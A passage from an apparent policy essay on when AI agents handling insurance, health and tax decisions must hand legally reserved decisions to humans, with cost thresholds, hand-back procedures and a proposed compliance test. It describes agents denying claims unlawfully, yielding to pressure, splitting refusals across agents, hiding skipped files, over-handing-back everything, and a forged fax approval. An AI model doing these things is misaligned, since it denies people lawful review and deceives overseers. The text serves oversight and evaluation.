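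The expected harm is 0.3 × $2,000 = $600, ten times the $60 cost of asking the doctor. With these figures, the agent should decide alone only if the probability that the decision involves a medical judgment is below 3% ($60 ÷ $2,000). A request for a 21st visit under a 20-visit limit might have a 1% chance of involving one, so the expected harm is $20 and the agent can refuse the visit. The calculation is rough because a doctor would miss some wrong refusals and would also correct some that the law lets software issue.

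The result depends heavily on whose losses count towards *H*. An insurer that counted only its own penalties might assume that 0.2% of patients appeal and that each appeal costs it $5,000. Its average loss per unlawful refusal would be $10, and its expected loss on the mismatched bill would be $3, so it would let the agent refuse. The agent could then be helping the insurer refuse claims unlawfully to save money. Any deployer that uses such a formula has to include the harm to the person affected, and someone outside the claims department has to approve the figure.

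A more basic objection is that nobody should put a price on a legal duty. The patient has a right to have a professional decide, however expensive a doctor's time becomes. A company that wants fewer hand-backs could also manipulate the calculation by lowering its estimate of the harm. The objection is right when the agent knows that a decision is reserved. The agent should hand back the denied scan in the table without any calculation, even if the doctor costs $600.

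It is less convincing where the uncertainty concerns whether a reservation exists. Somebody has to choose how much doubt should make the agent stop. A company that refuses to choose still sets a threshold, but one that nobody can inspect. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open the possibility that law-following agents should sometimes take some legal risk, partly because it is hard to predict how a law applies to particular facts. Askell and Carlsmith, writing about another context, suggest a useful limit. They favour firm rules over case-by-case judgment where errors are severe or where the absence of a rule would tempt people to manipulate the model. Under that approach, the agent would use the formula only for modest, reversible harms such as an unpaid bill, and would hand back any doubtful case in which the person could lose treatment, a home or their income.

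### Before, to whom and with what

The agent has to hand the decision back before anything takes effect. It should leave steps that are hard to undo, such as stopping a payment or notifying a credit agency, until after a person decides. A draft letter in a queue is harmless as long as the system cannot send it automatically.

An agent should hand a case back early enough for a person to decide it before the deadline. If a Californian health plan must answer a request by Monday and its doctors usually need two working days to get to a file, the agent has to pass it on by Thursday evening. It should work on possible refusals first, because those still need a person. If the doctor does not answer, the agent should alert a second one while there is still time, and should never treat silence as consent to refuse. For care that is about to expire, the plan can authorise the agent in advance to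 extend it until a professional has decided.

The agent must hand the decision to a person who can decide either way, not to a shared mailbox or an employee who may only confirm. An agent that had read the tax office's internal limits could have sent Pintarich's request to a more senior officer at once.

With the case, the agent should send:

- the decision to take and the deadline,
- the original documents, with links to the passages that matter,
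- evidence on both sides, including anything that does not fit the agent's own view,
- what is missing and who could supply it, such as the surgeon's telephone number,
- what the agent has already done, and the rule that made it stop.

It is less clear whether the agent should add a recommendation. The experiments described earlier found that people often follow wrong suggestions, but less so when they make their own decision first. A sensible approach is for the agent to show the doctor the evidence, let them record a provisional view, and only then reveal its own. Where the rules may not allow a recommendation, as with Colorado's October draft and the Texas law on insurers, the agent should leave its opinion out. Even a neutral summary can steer the reader, so the doctor needs the documents themselves.

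Once the doctor has decided, the agent carries out exactly that decision. If she approves one night in hospital instead of two, the agent should not revert to its own proposal, and the letter should name her. The agent also has to be sure that the decision came from her. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to treat instructions inside documents and search results as information, and to be warier of messages that loosen its limits than of messages that tighten them. So if a scanned fax contains the words "denial approved by medical director", the agent should verify that claim. If the fax contains "hold for physician review", the agent can alert a physician without first checking who wrote it.

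Finally, the agent should say that it has stopped. Under its constitution, Claude should be open about any part of a task it is not doing. If an agent sets aside 12 of 300 claims files without telling the claims manager, the manager may assume that all 300 are finished and miss the deadlines for those 12.

### Too late, too often, or in pieces

An agent hands a decision back too late if the person only sees the case after the refusal has gone out or the score has reached the bank. Handing it back before the outcome is final can also be too late if the person has no time to review it. A doctor who receives 40 files one hour before they are due can do little more than approve them, even though she formally makes the decision.

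Handing back too many decisions is easier to mistake for caution than handing back too few. If a health plan receives 1,000 requests and its agent can safely approve 700, doctors who spend five minutes on each of the other 300 need 25 hours. If the agent hands back all 1,000 and the doctors still have only 25 hours, each request gets a minute and a half. Patients with doubtful requests then lose most of the attention that the law meant for them. Someone should therefore look at unnecessary hand-backs and correct the agent's instructions, while also checking a sample of the cases that the agent decided itself.

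An agent can also split a decision so that no single step looks like one. For example, one agent might summarise applications, a second sort them by "completeness", a third close those that have been inactive for 14 days, and a fourth send a standard letter. Each step sounds clerical, but together they refuse an applicant whom the second agent put at the bottom. This can happen unintentionally when an agent divides a large job into small ones.

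The EU Court faced the same problem in the SCHUFA case, where the process was split between two companies, and OpenAI's reference to "other steps" also addresses it. Anthropic excludes internal drafting, research and summaries that are not the final recommendation. That is reasonable for a single memo, but it could exclude every step of a decision split among several agents if nobody looks at the whole process. The remedy is to keep one record for each applicant across all the agents, which must name the person who settled the outcome. If the record names nobody, the decision was solely automated, however many agents took part.

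Another agent's approval does not satisfy a legal requirement for human judgment. Under the constitution, an agent that directs other agents treats their results as information, not as instructions. If a "review agent" approves a denial, California's rule still requires a licensed person.

### Testing whether agents stop

An agent that knows the law may still fail to stop when it should. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that before entrusting agents with power, governments should verify that they obey the law even when instructed not to. The longer article proposes requiring a minimum score in such an evaluation before an agent can be deployed in some government roles. It suggests a lighter duty for private developers, who would disclose which laws their agents are meant to follow and how reliably the agents follow them.

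*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) studies how framing, context and social signals affect agents' compliance with rules. All three are present in an office, where a manager may call a refusal "a formality" or mention that the other teams cleared their queues days ago. When a law only implies that a decision is reserved for humans, the agent also has to notice the rule before it can comply.

A test for reserved decisions could use 200 tasks in which the agent has working tools and could actually send the letter. In 100 of them the law would reserve the decision, half expressly and half by implication. The other 100 would involve similar decisions that are not reserved, such as whether to cover a 21st visit under a 20-visit limit. The testers would count how many reserved decisions the agent took itself and how many ordinary ones it handed back. They would need both counts because an agent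 that handed back everything would never take a reserved decision. They could then repeat the tasks with an impatient manager, a deadline an hour away, or the work divided among four agents, and see how much the first count rises.

A lawyer would have to decide the right answer to each task beforehand, and lawyers will disagree about some of them. The disputed tasks are worth keeping as a separate group, because the agent should hand those cases back and state its doubt, and testers can check whether it does both.
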